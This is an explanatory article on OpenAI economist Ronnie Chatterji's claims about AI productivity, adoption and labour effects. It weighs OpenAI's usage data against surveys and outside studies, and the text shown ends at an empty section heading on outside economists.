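# Ronnie Chatterji on AI productivity, diffusion and economic growth

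## Chatterji's role and his argument

Aaron "Ronnie" Chatterji is a professor of business and public policy at Duke University and the first chief economist of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. He studies how generative AI (software that produces text, code or images on request) affects jobs, firms and economic growth. He expects it to make whole economies more productive, though slowly, and he thinks official statistics miss a good part of the value people already get from it. Other economists accept some of this but dispute the rest, especially the size and timing of any effect on growth.

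OpenAI (2024) announced his appointment on 22 October, with a remit ranging from job creation to the economic effects of building AI infrastructure. Under President Biden he had coordinated the CHIPS and Science Act, the $52 billion law meant to rebuild American semiconductor manufacturing, and served as acting deputy director of the National Economic Council. He had also been chief economist of the Commerce Department and, under President Obama, a senior economist at the Council of Economic Advisers. He holds a Berkeley doctorate and has worked at Goldman Sachs and taught at Harvard Business School, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Science, Innovation, and Economic Growth* (2025).

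Chatterji described his team in an August 2026 interview, iCapital's *The Bridge Ep 018, Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI*. One group studies the future of work, and another studies how businesses adopt AI. A third works on what he calls the AGI economy, meaning questions that the usual economic tools don't fit. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can do.) When OpenAI broke up its AGI Readiness team in October 2024, Chatterji took over responsibility for that team's existing economic research, according to Fortune (2024).

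Much of the team's published work draws on records that only OpenAI holds, such as what people ask ChatGPT and how heavily business customers use it. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, a 2026 paper that Chatterji co-wrote with Johnston, Holtz and others, traces the use of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work. An agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out tasks with several steps, whereas a chatbot only answers questions.

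### What "productivity" means here

Suppose a bakery bakes 800 loaves in 80 hours of work. Its labour productivity, or output per hour worked, is ten loaves. The next year it adds 10 per cent more equipment and bakes 896 loaves in the same 80 hours, so labour productivity rises by 12 per cent. Economists usually weight capital at about a third, its rough share of national income, which attributes about 3 of the 12 points to the extra equipment. The other 9 or so are growth in total factor productivity (TFP), which is output for a given amount of labour and capital together. Better scheduling or fewer burnt loaves would raise TFP.

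AI can also raise GDP through capital spending, without making anyone more productive. If a company spends $1 billion on building a data centre, statisticians count the construction as investment, and GDP rises during the work even if nobody ever uses the building. Chatterji told iCapital that estimates of how much this spending has recently supported US GDP range from about a quarter of a percentage point to one point. He distinguishes this effect from productivity, which he defined in a talk at Columbia Business School as "for a given set of inputs, generating more outputs". That definition describes TFP, a stricter measure than output per hour, which can rise because a country has installed a lot of new equipment even if TFP stays flat.

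A general-purpose technology is one that firms use across the economy and that brings its full benefits only after they change how they work. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a paper by Federal Reserve staff, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) write that such a technology spreads widely, leads to further inventions and keeps improving. Electricity is the standard example. Factories that replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained little. The big gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor and laid out the floor to suit the work.

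While firms make that kind of change, their measured productivity can get worse. An insurer might take ten of its hundred claims handlers off claims work for a year to work out how the firm should use AI. Paid hours would stay the same, but the firm would settle 10 per cent fewer claims. What the ten learn is an investment, but statisticians don't record it as output. Later, all hundred would handle claims again with a better process and settle far more than before. Economists call the dip and recovery the productivity J-curve, after its shape on a chart.

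### The argument

Chatterji argues that AI is a general-purpose technology that people and firms are adopting unusually fast. In his view, this use creates economic value only where organisations deploy AI well and adapt to it, so productivity statistics are the last to change.

At Columbia, Chatterji compared AI to electricity, computing and the internet. Few economists would object. Philip Lane, chief economist of the European Central Bank (ECB), made the same comparison in a speech (Lane 2026, *AI and the euro area economy*), and Carollo and colleagues think AI appears to have all three characteristics of a general-purpose technology. But that classification doesn't establish how much growth will follow, or when.

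AI may differ from earlier technologies in how quickly people adopt it. In July 2025 OpenAI (2025) called ChatGPT the fastest-adopted consumer technology in history. OpenAI has an interest in that claim, but Lane, who works from the ECB's surveys of firms and consumers, also sees "quite rapid adoption compared to previous general purpose technologies", as quoted in The Star's *AI won’t be substitute for human workers, OpenAI economist says* (2026). Carollo and colleagues agree that adoption is growing rapidly in the United States, but add that most firms still use AI lightly or not at all.

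Chatterji told his Columbia audience that benchmarks and demonstrations show what a model can do in controlled settings, but that a firm gets sustained gains only after it has rethought its workflows, roles and incentives. He sees small firms moving faster because they have no old systems to rebuild. Large firms face regulation, reputational risk and internal complexity, and they can't adopt AI as they would an ordinary software product. In most organisations, a few heavy users get far more from the tools than the average employee does. He treats this as mainly a management problem, and calls the gap between what AI can do and what people do with it a "capability overhang".

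If all that is right, productivity is, in his words, "the lagging indicator for AI's impact". His team has been studying the railway, the semiconductor and the internet, and he told iCapital that even these took a while to appear in the statistics. The J-curve predicts flat productivity figures in the early years, but the figures would also be flat if AI did very little. To tell the two apart, one has to check whether firms that use AI heavily produce more than similar firms that don't, since that difference should appear before the overall figures change.

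Chatterji seems to accept this. He wants better real-time indicators, and he told iCapital that the returns to adoption would be "the story of the next quarter". But OpenAI's own enterprise report that month showed no correlation between AI use and revenue per employee, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s 69-page report on ChatGPT enterprise adoption doesn’t address the biggest question*.

His emphasis has changed since 2025. On OpenAI's podcast that year, he talked mostly about what the tools would make possible: programmers writing many times more code, small businesses and African farmers getting expert advice they could never afford, and major discoveries in drugs and materials within a couple of years. The July 2025 announcement mostly cited time saved, such as nearly six hours a week for teachers. By December, in the MIT Sloan Management Review interview, he distinguished between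 the immediate boost from chips and data centres and later productivity gains, and asked when and how those gains would come.

Chatterji once presented AI's economic effects as a prospect, but he now more often presents them as something to measure. In August 2026 he told iCapital that how deeply firms use AI now matters more than how many use it. Asked for the most important economic question about AI, he said it was whether AI will drive growth at all. Some of this change may be due to audience, since a company podcast encourages enthusiasm. Parts of his view have also stayed the same. He had already named human judgement as a bottleneck in 2025, and in 2026 he still picked scientific discovery as the thing to watch.

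### Complement or substitute

Chatterji also argues that AI mostly complements workers, making their effort more valuable, rather than doing their jobs in their place. On 30 June 2026, in conversation with Lane at the ECB's annual forum in Sintra, Portugal, he illustrated this with the story of his father, an economist whose work looked highly vulnerable when he first put a personal computer in his office in 1985. His father had been running regressions with punch cards on a mainframe that filled a room. The personal computer let him run them at his desk and, over time, made him more productive.

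The example works for economists, but it leaves out the clerks who punched the cards, whose work the desktop computer replaced. The same technology can complement an expert and replace the expert's support staff, so the example can't show how gains and losses balance across a workforce.

Chatterji said at Sintra that software developers' jobs had not shrunk as much as many people had predicted when AI learned to code. People in San Francisco credit the Jevons paradox, the idea that making something cheaper to use can raise total use of it. "It's just a downward sloping demand curve," he said, as reported in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Economist Says Jobs Data Disproves AI Unemployment Fears*. Suppose AI doubles the software a programmer can write in an hour and the price of software halves. Firms then need 50 per cent more programming hours if customers buy three times as much software, but 25 per cent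 fewer if they buy one and a half times as much. Hours rise only if purchases more than double, and whether demand grows that much will vary from one occupation to the next.

His team has built this condition into its research. In an April 2026 report, OpenAI argued that exposure, the share of a job's tasks that AI could do, is too imprecise on its own to predict which jobs will change first. In its AI Jobs Transition Framework, which it applied to 921 occupations, OpenAI also considers whether a person remains central to the work and whether lower costs would raise demand enough to absorb the productivity gains.

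Other support for the complement claim has weakened. In October 2025, OpenAI's researchers pointed out that most people used ChatGPT for help with decisions, and took this as a sign that it enhances jobs (Nextgov, *OpenAI researchers see current chatbot use supporting — not replacing — workers*, 2025). Since then, people have begun handing over whole tasks. Johnston and colleagues found that the share of individual Codex users who had given it at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours grew nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. Delegation on that scale may still complement the person who delegates, but usage patterns alone are no longer enough to support the claim.

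The labour-market evidence is thin on both sides. Carollo and colleagues judge the effects so far small and somewhat mixed. The best-known contrary finding comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a Stanford paper that Chandar co-wrote. In *AI and Labor Markets*, Chandar (2025) describes the Stanford paper as early large-scale evidence consistent with a disproportionate impact on entry-level workers. Chatterji praised the Stanford paper to iCapital but noted that some other explanations can't be ruled out. He said that, in the job market, he worries most about people starting their careers. He also conceded that AI might eventually do some remote, routine jobs entirely.

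The growth argument doesn't depend on the claim that AI complements workers, though that claim does bear on who gains. Output per hour rises when AI helps a hundred people do more, and also when a firm uses it to get the same output from eighty.

### Who can check the evidence

Chatterji advises businesses to use AI more deeply, and his employer sells more when they follow that advice. Outsiders can test his reasoning, but they can't freely inspect the ChatGPT and Codex records behind many of his figures.

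The Codex paper is a fair example of the arrangement. Two of its authors, David Holtz of Columbia and Prasanna Tambe of Wharton, are outside academics who worked on it as paid OpenAI contractors. Its reviewers included Sarah Friar, whom OpenAI hired as chief financial officer in 2024, according to Fortune (2024). The research team seems to sit close to the finance side of the company, since OpenAI's job advert *Economist* lists a post on the team under Finance. To its credit, the paper discloses the payments and the reviewers' names.

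OpenAI has since given outside researchers somewhat more access. It lists part-time economists in residence, visiting doctoral students and a first group of fourteen outside researchers or teams in its Economic Research Exchange, including Edward Miguel of Berkeley and Anders Humlum of Chicago. But OpenAI selects these collaborators and supports their projects, which falls short of letting any qualified sceptic repeat the analyses.

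There has been an open dispute about what the team may publish. Tom Cunningham, an economist on the team, left in September 2025. In a farewell message, he described a tension between doing serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025), which relays reporting by Wired. Wired's unnamed sources said that at least one more member of the team had left and that OpenAI had grown wary of publishing on harms such as job displacement. Miles Brundage, who led the AGI Readiness team, made a similar complaint when he left in October 2024, saying he found it hard to publish on everything he thought important.

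OpenAI denied suppressing research. Its spokesperson, Rob Friedlander, said it had expanded its economic research since hiring Chatterji and that the team studies disruption as well as benefits. (Friedlander is also thanked in the Codex paper's acknowledgements for editorial feedback.) Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, wrote to staff that OpenAI should talk about hard subjects, but that as the leading company putting AI into the world it is "expected to take agency for the outcomes". One can read that as a call for responsibility or as a reason to hold back bad news.

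The public evidence that OpenAI suppressed unfavorable findings consists of a farewell message and anonymous sources, and the company did publish the unflattering revenue result that Forlini picked up. Nobody has shown that any figure it published is false. The likelier problem is selective publication, which can mislead readers even if every published report is accurate. So OpenAI's counts of who uses its products deserve considerable trust, but its inferences about the value of that use are more credible when someone outside the company finds the same thing.

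One project might have provided some of that outside support. In July 2025 OpenAI announced that Chatterji would spend twelve months working with Jason Furman of Harvard, formerly Obama's chief economic adviser, and Michael Strain of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank. They were to develop a research agenda and metrics for AI's effect on jobs and productivity, based at a new OpenAI workshop in Washington. The twelve months ended in July 2026, and the three appear to have published nothing together, including the promised metrics.

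In *A More Nuanced Analysis of AI's Effect on Jobs*, Strain expects AI to create winners and losers but, on balance, to raise workers' productivity, wages and incomes. Furman had come to believe by March 2026 that the national productivity figures already reflect a boost from AI, according to Imas in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*. If Furman is right, the lag in Chatterji's argument is already ending. Carollo and colleagues, who did most of their analysis in June 2026, attribute the recent pickup in productivity to factors at work before generative AI spread.

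## How quickly AI use spreads among people, countries and firms

AI can't raise national productivity until people and firms use it. There is strong evidence that individuals have adopted it quickly. Estimates of firms' use depend heavily on how use is defined, and those for American firms in late 2025 range from 18 to 78 per cent.

### Individual users

In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) studied ChatGPT's consumer product from its launch in November 2022 to July 2025, and estimated that about 10 per cent of the world's adults had adopted it by the end of that period. OpenAI's summary of the study, *How people are using ChatGPT*, puts weekly users at 700 million. That figure may be slightly too high because it can count some logged-out people more than once, as Ars Technica noted in an article reposted on aggregoctt.

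The researchers sampled conversations and classified them with software so that nobody read users' messages. David Deming, a Harvard economist and co-author, wrote on his forklightning blog that they used OpenAI's GPT-5 to classify messages by topic, by what the user wanted and by whether they concerned work. OpenAI gives the sample as 1.5 million conversations, while a summary by Grounding Page describes a uniform sample of about 1.1 million. Both figures are large enough that sampling error hardly matters, but misclassification could matter more. For example, a teacher and a parent might ask for help with the same worksheet in the same words, so the software could not tell from the wording that only the teacher's request was for work.

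According to Egypt Innovate, messages unrelated to work rose from 53 per cent of the total to more than 70 per cent in about a year. Work use also grew, but more slowly. If the total quadrupled while the share for work fell from 47 to 28 per cent, for example, the number of work messages would still more than double. But most of the rapid spread that Chatterji points to has happened outside work. Use outside work may well make people better off, but it doesn't directly raise any firm's output.

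Practical guidance, seeking information and writing made up nearly 80 per cent of ChatGPT conversations. Writing was the most common work task, and programming was a small share of use. Chatterji and colleagues classed 49 per cent of messages as "asking" (seeking information or advice), 40 per cent as "doing" (having ChatGPT produce something) and 11 per cent as "expressing". Asking was growing and users rated it highly. They concluded that ChatGPT creates economic value through decision support, especially in knowledge-intensive jobs. This is an inference from what people ask for. Good advice can plausibly improve people's work, but chat records don't show whether users took the advice or whether their decisions turned out well.

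OpenAI has since turned this research into Signals, a regular series of public data launched in February (OpenAI, 2026). It covers accounts that individuals manage but not business accounts or Codex, so it probably understates use at work. By August, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), more than a billion people were using ChatGPT. They were also more varied than the early adopters. Among users whose names suggest a gender, the share with typically feminine names rose from 37 per cent in January 2024 to 52 per cent in July 2025. Over the following year, people over 35 made up a growing share of users in nearly every country, and by June 2026 more than half of active users wrote mainly in a language other than English.

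The August post also describes a shift from asking ChatGPT questions to having it do things. Its main statistic is that people are more than twice as likely to use ChatGPT for "doing" at work as outside work. That compares two settings at the same time, so it can't show a change over time.

Independent data from poorer countries don't show such a change in ordinary chats. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a separate study with nearly the same title as the 2025 one, examined 202,590 conversations donated by 1,252 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. The delegation of tasks did not grow over three years. Most use was personal in all four countries, and coursework was about as common as paid work. People who donate their chats may differ from other users, and chat histories would miss most of the delegation that now happens through agents such as Codex. Still, these findings give little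 reason to assume that new ChatGPT users in these countries are more productive workers.

### Are poorer countries catching up?

ChatGPT has grown fastest, in relative terms, in poorer countries. By May 2025, its growth rate in the lowest-income countries was more than four times that in the highest-income ones. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that from July 2023 to June 2026, weekly users multiplied most in Africa, Asia and countries that score low on the UN's Human Development Index, which combines income, schooling and life expectancy.

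In August OpenAI went further and wrote that "the adoption gap is closing". Neither measure it offers can show this if the gap means the difference in how many people use ChatGPT.

AI use can grow faster in a poor country than in a rich one while the gap between them widens. If a poor country goes from 1 user per 100 adults to 5 while a rich one goes from 10 to 30, use grows fivefold in the poor country and threefold in the rich one, but the difference between them widens from 9 users per 100 adults to 25. The poor country has gained ground in relative terms, because the rich country now has six times its rate of use instead of ten times. If that continued, the absolute gap would eventually shrink too, because the rich country would run out of new users, but it could widen for years first.

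OpenAI also ranks countries by messages sent per person. Among the 144 countries compared in the second quarter of 2026, Peru, Uruguay and Costa Rica rose furthest. In the first quarter, the Dominican Republic climbed from 53rd to 44th. A country can rise in rank while falling further behind the leader. For example, a country in 53rd place might send 20 messages per person while the nine countries just above it each send between 21 and 22. If it rises to 23 and they don't change, it moves up nine places. If the leading country goes from 100 to 110 in the same period, the gap between the two grows from 80 to 87. Any reordering also moves some countries up and others down, so some will climb in any quarter, whether or not the gap narrows.

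OpenAI was more careful in May, when its *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) described changes in rank as "relative movement, not total usage". The country map in OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), updated in October, still shows ranks. A chart of users per 100 adults would show how much adoption differs between countries.

Surveys found that the gap in AI use among rich countries was widening. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, surveyed workers in the United States and six European countries in mid-2025 and again in early 2026. By the second round, 43 per cent of American workers used generative AI for their jobs, against 32 per cent of the Europeans. The American share had risen by 3.6 percentage points since the first round, compared with 0.1 to 1.1 points in Germany, France and Italy, which started lowest. The surveys didn't cover Peru, so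 they can't refute OpenAI's claim about it, but they show that a gap can widen even where people can buy the same products.

Bick and colleagues found that differences in workers' occupations and characteristics and in the industries and sizes of firms accounted for 55 per cent of the average gap with the United States. When they added whether employers encouraged staff to use AI, they could account for nearly all of it. That fits Chatterji's view that adoption is largely a management problem, but it doesn't prove it, since managers may be quicker to encourage AI where their staff already use it. The two research teams also overlap, since Deming co-wrote both this paper and the 2025 ChatGPT study, though the survey data here don't come from OpenAI.

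### The 28 per cent figure

Pew Research Center's *34% of U.S. adults have used ChatGPT* found that 28 per cent of employed US adults used ChatGPT for work, up from 8 per cent two years earlier. It was based on a survey of 5,123 adults in February and March 2025. OpenAI has repeatedly cited the 28 per cent figure, but describes the group it covers differently on different pages.

In its July 2025 announcement, however, OpenAI applied the 28 per cent to "employed US adults who have ever used ChatGPT". If 400 of every 1,000 employed adults have tried ChatGPT, then 280 of the 1,000 use it for work on Pew's definition, but only 112 do on the announcement's wording. OpenAI's *ChatGPT usage and adoption patterns at work* correctly gives the figure as a share of all employed adults. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has proof its tools are making workers more productive* gives it as a share of all US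 adults, which would include retired people and others without jobs.

Pew's wording is the one to use, since Pew ran the survey. The error in OpenAI's announcement understates how widely ChatGPT was used, so it was probably a careless mistake rather than spin. The figure is also dated. By February 2026, 44 per cent of US adults had used ChatGPT for any purpose, according to The Next Web (2026), up from 34 per cent a year before.

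### Firms that buy ChatGPT Enterprise

OpenAI's most detailed evidence on firms comes from ChatGPT Enterprise, the version that employers buy and manage centrally. In *How Organizations Use AI*, Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026) linked the product's records to employees' job titles, software-generated classifications of their messages and the finances of US public companies, with data up to March 2026. Three of the five authors work at OpenAI, and the other two, the academics Holtz and Tambe, were again paid contractors.

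To study who uses ChatGPT, the researchers analysed 17.4 million messages from 1,764 organisations, all sent six months after each organisation adopted the product. To study tasks, they used 8.7 million messages from 973 of those organisations, which a classifier sorted into 60 categories. For the financial comparison, they matched usage to 417 public companies and compared these with 11,784 others. The 417 come from a random sample of the customers they could match, because OpenAI didn't want to reveal too much about its business.

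Total output, measured in tokens (the small units of text or code that a model generates), grew about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. Among firms that had already adopted by June 2025, it grew about fourfold. If June's output is 1, total output rose by about 6, and these existing customers accounted for about 3 of that increase. The other half of the growth came from new customers.

Use began to grow faster in early 2026 in every group of customers, whether they had joined recently or two years before. The researchers infer that something affected all customers at once, and a better product is an obvious possible cause. But tokens are only a rough measure of work. If a new model writes answers twice as long, output doubles even when staff ask the same questions. The mix of products has also changed. Codex produced little of the output in the period studied, but 64 per cent of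 enterprise customers' combined ChatGPT and Codex tokens by June 2026, according to OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026).

The public companies that adopted were much larger than the rest. The median adopter had revenue of about $2.3 billion in 2024, compared with $210 million for other companies, and spent $113 million on research and development, compared with $10 million. Companies in the top 5 per cent by revenue were 9.8 percentage points more likely to adopt. In earlier years, adopters had also tended to spend more per employee on administration, sales and research, which the authors treat as a sign of organisational capability.

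These data only partly support Chatterji's view that small firms move faster. Large companies were more likely to buy ChatGPT Enterprise, but those that did used it less per employee. The sample includes only public companies, so it doesn't show how start-ups or small private firms behave. A company counted as a "non-adopter" may also use another provider's AI heavily.

Chatterji and colleagues state that none of these comparisons is causal. Much of the data on companies' size and spending predates their adoption of ChatGPT, so ChatGPT can't have produced the differences. The heaviest users tended to have higher revenue per employee, but when the authors adjusted for size, assets and industry, the estimates were too imprecise to be conclusive. They don't estimate AI's effect on productivity, and they warn that rapid adoption "should therefore not be equated with immediate productivity transformation".

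Early-career staff and trainees sent eight or nine more ChatGPT messages a week than the average active user at the same company, and managers and executives sent fewer. Yet early-career staff made up only about 7 per cent of active users at the average firm, while managers and directors made up 24 per cent. The researchers didn't know how many people each firm employed in each role, so they couldn't tell what share of junior staff used ChatGPT.

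OpenAI's summary is less precise on both points. It says adopters have "stronger financial measures", but its examples are more assets, workers and research spending, which mostly mean that adopters are big. It suggests that early-career workers may have a "comparative advantage" in using AI. The paper shows only that early-career workers who use AI send more messages, perhaps because they have more routine writing to do or need more help.

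The summary adds that many surveys report more AI use among leaders, and that OpenAI's records show "the opposite". Both could be right if, for example, eight of ten executives use ChatGPT and send 10 messages a week each, while four of ten trainees use it and send 23 each. Executives would then be twice as likely to use it, even though the trainees who use it send more than twice as many messages. The summary hedges with words such as "potential" and "may", but a manager who read only the summary would draw a stronger conclusion than the paper supports.

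### What surveys of workers and firms add

OpenAI's records cover only its own customers. Measuring how much of an economy uses AI requires surveying people and firms that might not use it at all, and the results vary widely. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, compares three American surveys from the end of 2025. The Census Bureau surveys businesses, the Real-Time Population Survey covers individuals, and the Survey of Business Uncertainty covers senior executives.

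| Survey | What the figure means | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | Firms that use AI | 18% |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Workers who use generative AI for work | 41% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Workers whose firm uses language models | 54% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Workers whose firm uses any AI | 78% |

Much of the difference between survey estimates of AI use comes from what each survey counts. For example, an economy might have one firm of 1,000 people and 99 firms of ten people each, with AI used only by 300 people at the large firm. Then 1 per cent of firms use AI, about 15 per cent of workers use it, and about 50 per cent of workers are at a firm that uses it. In the real economy, most firms are small, most people work for larger ones, and the largest firms are the most likely to use AI.

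Survey results also depend on how the questions are worded. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services", so a bakery that used ChatGPT only to write adverts could reasonably answer no. The bureau now asks about use in any business function. Bick and colleagues think even the new question misses a good deal of AI use, because it doesn't list specific technologies as the European survey does. They project from European patterns that about 34 per cent of US firms used AI in 2025, twice the share the Census Bureau found with its new question. The executive survey may instead overstate AI use, because executives answer a question about their own use before one about their firm's, which could prompt more of them to say yes.

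*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analyses Census Bureau survey answers from about 117,000 businesses, collected between November 2025 and February 2026. Eighteen per cent of firms used AI, or 32 per cent when weighted by employment, which is still well below the executives' figure of 78 per cent. Among firms that used AI, 57 per cent used it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing, strategy, and IT. Only about 10 per cent of the firms surveyed responded, so the results rely on those firms being similar to the ones that didn't.

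In OpenAI's enterprise paper, more than half of active users wrote documents with ChatGPT in a given week, nearly half did technical digital work, and many also used it for research, planning or legal questions. TechInformed, which looked at both studies, noted that these percentages aren't comparable with the Census Bureau's, which suggest much narrower use. If a marketing team used ChatGPT to draft copy, research competitors, plan a campaign and analyse the results, OpenAI would record four kinds of task, while the Census Bureau would record one business function.

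OpenAI can count every message its customers send, without relying on anyone's memory, but it can't see firms that never signed up or its customers' use of rival products. A representative survey covers both, but its accuracy depends on whether respondents know what their colleagues do and how they interpret "using AI". Surveys also tend to make little distinction between a firm that tried a chatbot once and one that has rebuilt its customer service around AI.

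Firms that already use AI are using far more of it, while new firms are adopting it slowly. OpenAI's enterprise output grew sevenfold in nine months. The Census Bureau's measure of AI adoption among firms rose from about 18 per cent at the end of 2025 to 19.8 per cent on 3 May 2026, according to Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms*. Chatterji's claim of unusually fast adoption is therefore well supported for individuals and for OpenAI's business customers, but the Census figures don't yet support it for American firms as a whole.

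## Whether AI use raises the output of workers and firms

Many workers who use AI say it saves them time, but few executives have seen an effect on their firms' sales per employee. Software developers who adopt AI tools write far more code but release only somewhat more software. Chatterji thinks the technology is already good enough for larger gains and that most people and firms haven't learned to use it well. Outside studies partly support him. But his explanation is hard to disprove unless someone specifies what firms should achieve after reorganising to use AI, and by when.

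### Time saved

Chatterji's team presented its first evidence in July 2025 in a note that TechRadar calls *Unlocking Economic Opportunity*. OpenAI wrote in the accompanying announcement that ChatGPT had saved teachers nearly six hours a week and Pennsylvania state workers an average of 95 minutes a day. The state workers' savings, on tasks such as drafting and research, would add up to almost a full working day each week, according to Tech.co's *These Sectors Are Seeing the Biggest AI Productivity Gains*.

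OpenAI credited the teachers' savings to ChatGPT alone, but teachers who used AI tools of any kind estimated the figure themselves (Gecker, 2025, *Teachers who used AI tools to help with grading and lessons*).

Tech.co also describes a laboratory experiment in which consultants using GPT-4 worked 25 per cent faster, did 12 per cent more tasks and produced work of 40 per cent higher quality. An experiment like this is better evidence than a survey because researchers can compare people with and without the tool. But the researchers also choose the tasks, and gains on those tasks may not carry over to the whole projects a consultancy sells, which include winning the client and agreeing on what to recommend.

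Chatterji wrote the foreword to OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025). The report drew on a survey of 9,000 workers at almost 100 companies. Three-quarters of the workers said AI had improved the speed or quality of their work. ChatGPT Enterprise users reported saving 40 to 60 minutes per active day, and those in data science, engineering and communications reported saving 60 to 80.

OpenAI dropped the word "active" from its list of key findings, and Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Finds AI Saves Workers Nearly an Hour a Day on Average* (2025) left it out too. The word makes a big difference, because someone who saves 50 minutes on each day she uses ChatGPT, but uses it on only three working days in ten, saves an average of 15 minutes per working day. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) found similar average savings in Denmark, of 3 per cent, or roughly 14 minutes of an eight-hour day.

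A survey of paying customers' staff can show which workers find AI most useful and for what, but not how much faster they work. Nobody timed the same people without AI, so respondents have to guess how long a task would have taken. Three-quarters of them also said that AI let them do things they couldn't do before, and it isn't clear what "time saved" means for those tasks. The sample probably leans towards satisfied users, since companies that saw no use for ChatGPT Enterprise didn't buy it.

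OpenAI also found that people who used ChatGPT for about seven types of task reported five times the savings of people who used it for about four. It concluded that benefits "scale directly with depth of use". That may be true, but people's jobs could explain both the heavier use and the larger savings. A data analyst, for example, has more work that suits AI than a receptionist does.

Even when AI saves workers time, their firms don't necessarily produce more. Suppose a lawyer drafts a contract in one hour instead of two. If she uses the saved hour to draft another contract, her firm produces more. If a partner still takes three days to review each contract, the drafts pile up and the firm produces no more than before. In the Danish survey, 85 per cent of chatbot users said they put the time they saved into other work. But chatbots also created new work, some of which was checking what they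 had written.

Time saved by AI can become output, as it did at the Spanish bank BBVA. Its chatbot in Mexico answers more than 9,000 routine legal queries a year, which freed the equivalent of three full-time staff to help produce over 11,000 checks of who may sign for a company. However, OpenAI chose which successes to publish in its report, so they don't show how often other customers get similar results.

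### The capability overhang

Chatterji blames disappointing results on the capability overhang, the gap between what AI models can do and how people use them. At a conference in February 2026 he described a Goldilocks problem, according to Semafor's *AI’s challenge is not the tech, but the user* (2026). Some employees give AI tasks that are too small, such as using a chatbot as a search engine, and others give it tasks that are too big, such as solving a billion-dollar problem. He called closing this gap "the biggest story in AI in 2026".

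OpenAI had tried to measure that gap a month earlier in *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026). It counted the reasoning tokens, the text a model generates while it works through a problem, used by subscribers to the $20-a-month Plus plan. Power users, at the 95th percentile, used seven times as many as the median subscriber. They used almost three times as many per message, so they seem to send harder requests as well as more of them.

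OpenAI acknowledges that this measure compares users with each other rather than with what the models can do. The typical subscriber may have less for AI to do, so a florist who uses ChatGPT to edit two emails a day isn't necessarily missing six-sevenths of its value. The December report has more direct evidence of unused features. Among people who used ChatGPT Enterprise at least monthly, 19 per cent had never tried its data analysis and 14 per cent had never tried a reasoning model. Among daily users, those shares were 3 and 1 per cent.

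OpenAI also found that Plus subscribers in the leading countries used three times as many reasoning tokens each as those in the lagging ones, and that Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam had the highest averages. But $20 a month is a larger share of income in Pakistan than in Germany, so, as OpenAI points out, Pakistanis who pay it may be unusually keen users. The ranking may therefore depend more on who subscribes than on how well a country uses AI. OpenAI had a commercial reason to stress the gap, since it used the same report to promote its partnerships with governments.

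For companies, OpenAI attributes the problem to "organizational readiness" rather than to the models or tools. It says leading firms connect AI to company data, turn good individual uses into shared workflows, train staff and have executives who actively support the work. About a quarter of its enterprise customers had not connected AI to their company data.

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) provide some outside support for this in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*. They surveyed Danish workers in 11 occupations highly exposed to AI, such as accountants, teachers and software developers. Where employers did nothing to promote chatbots, about 40 per cent of workers had used one at work and 7 per cent used one daily. Where employers encouraged use, supplied a chatbot and trained staff, the shares were 93 and 28 per cent, and 19 per cent of workers said they saved more than an hour a day. Employers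 may make more effort where chatbots are already more useful, but the differences are large.

### Frontier firms and agents

OpenAI calls the business customers that use its products most "frontier firms" and argues that the gap between them and other firms is widening. It has published two series on this, with different definitions.

| | Spring 2026 series | August 2026 series |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier firms | 95th percentile of use | Top 10% of use |
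| Compared with | Typical firms | Middle 10% of firms |
| Tokens counted | Per worker | Per active user |
| Gap at the start | 2 times (April 2025) | 2.6 times (January 2026) |
| Gap at the end | 3.5 times (spring 2026) | 8.3 times (June 2026) |

The spring figures come from OpenAI's *How frontier firms are pulling ahead* and the August ones from OpenAI's *Enterprise signals*. Together they don't establish that the gap grew from 2 to 8.3 times in fourteen months, because a change of definition can produce a jump like that without any change in what firms do. Suppose that, among 100 firms, the typical one generates 1 million tokens per user, nine of the top ten generate 3.5 million each, and the tenth generates 50 million. The firm at the 95th percentile is then 3.5 times as intensive as the typical firm, but the top ten average more than eight times.

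The August series shows the gap roughly tripling in five months on one definition. But OpenAI ranks its customers again each month, so June's frontier firms may not be the same companies as January's, and the gap can widen without any one company pulling steadily ahead.

Agents probably explain much of the increase. Codex already accounted for most of the tokens in June. If an accountant asks a chatbot how to merge two spreadsheets, it might generate 300 tokens of instructions. An agent asked to do the job might write a program, run it, hit an error, fix it and report back, generating 10,000 tokens. The accountant gets one merged spreadsheet either way, and although the agent saves her more effort, it doesn't save her anywhere near 33 times as much. An agent that fails and retries also generates more tokens than one that succeeds at once. OpenAI calls tokens an imperfect measure of business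 value.

OpenAI's own staff are an extreme case of growth in AI use. Johnston and colleagues report that the company's median researcher generated more than 50 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025, and its median legal employee 13 times as many. This growth does not mean that the researchers became 50 times as productive.

Agents are also spreading beyond programming. Between February and the August report, the number of legal staff at enterprise customers who used Codex each week grew 108-fold, compared with fivefold for engineers. Growth that fast suggests that very few legal staff used it in February. Cisco, the networking company, reported that Codex saved it more than 1,500 engineering hours a month, a measure closer to output than the number of users. That is the working time of about nine full-time engineers, which is useful but modest for a company of Cisco's size.

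### What outside economists find

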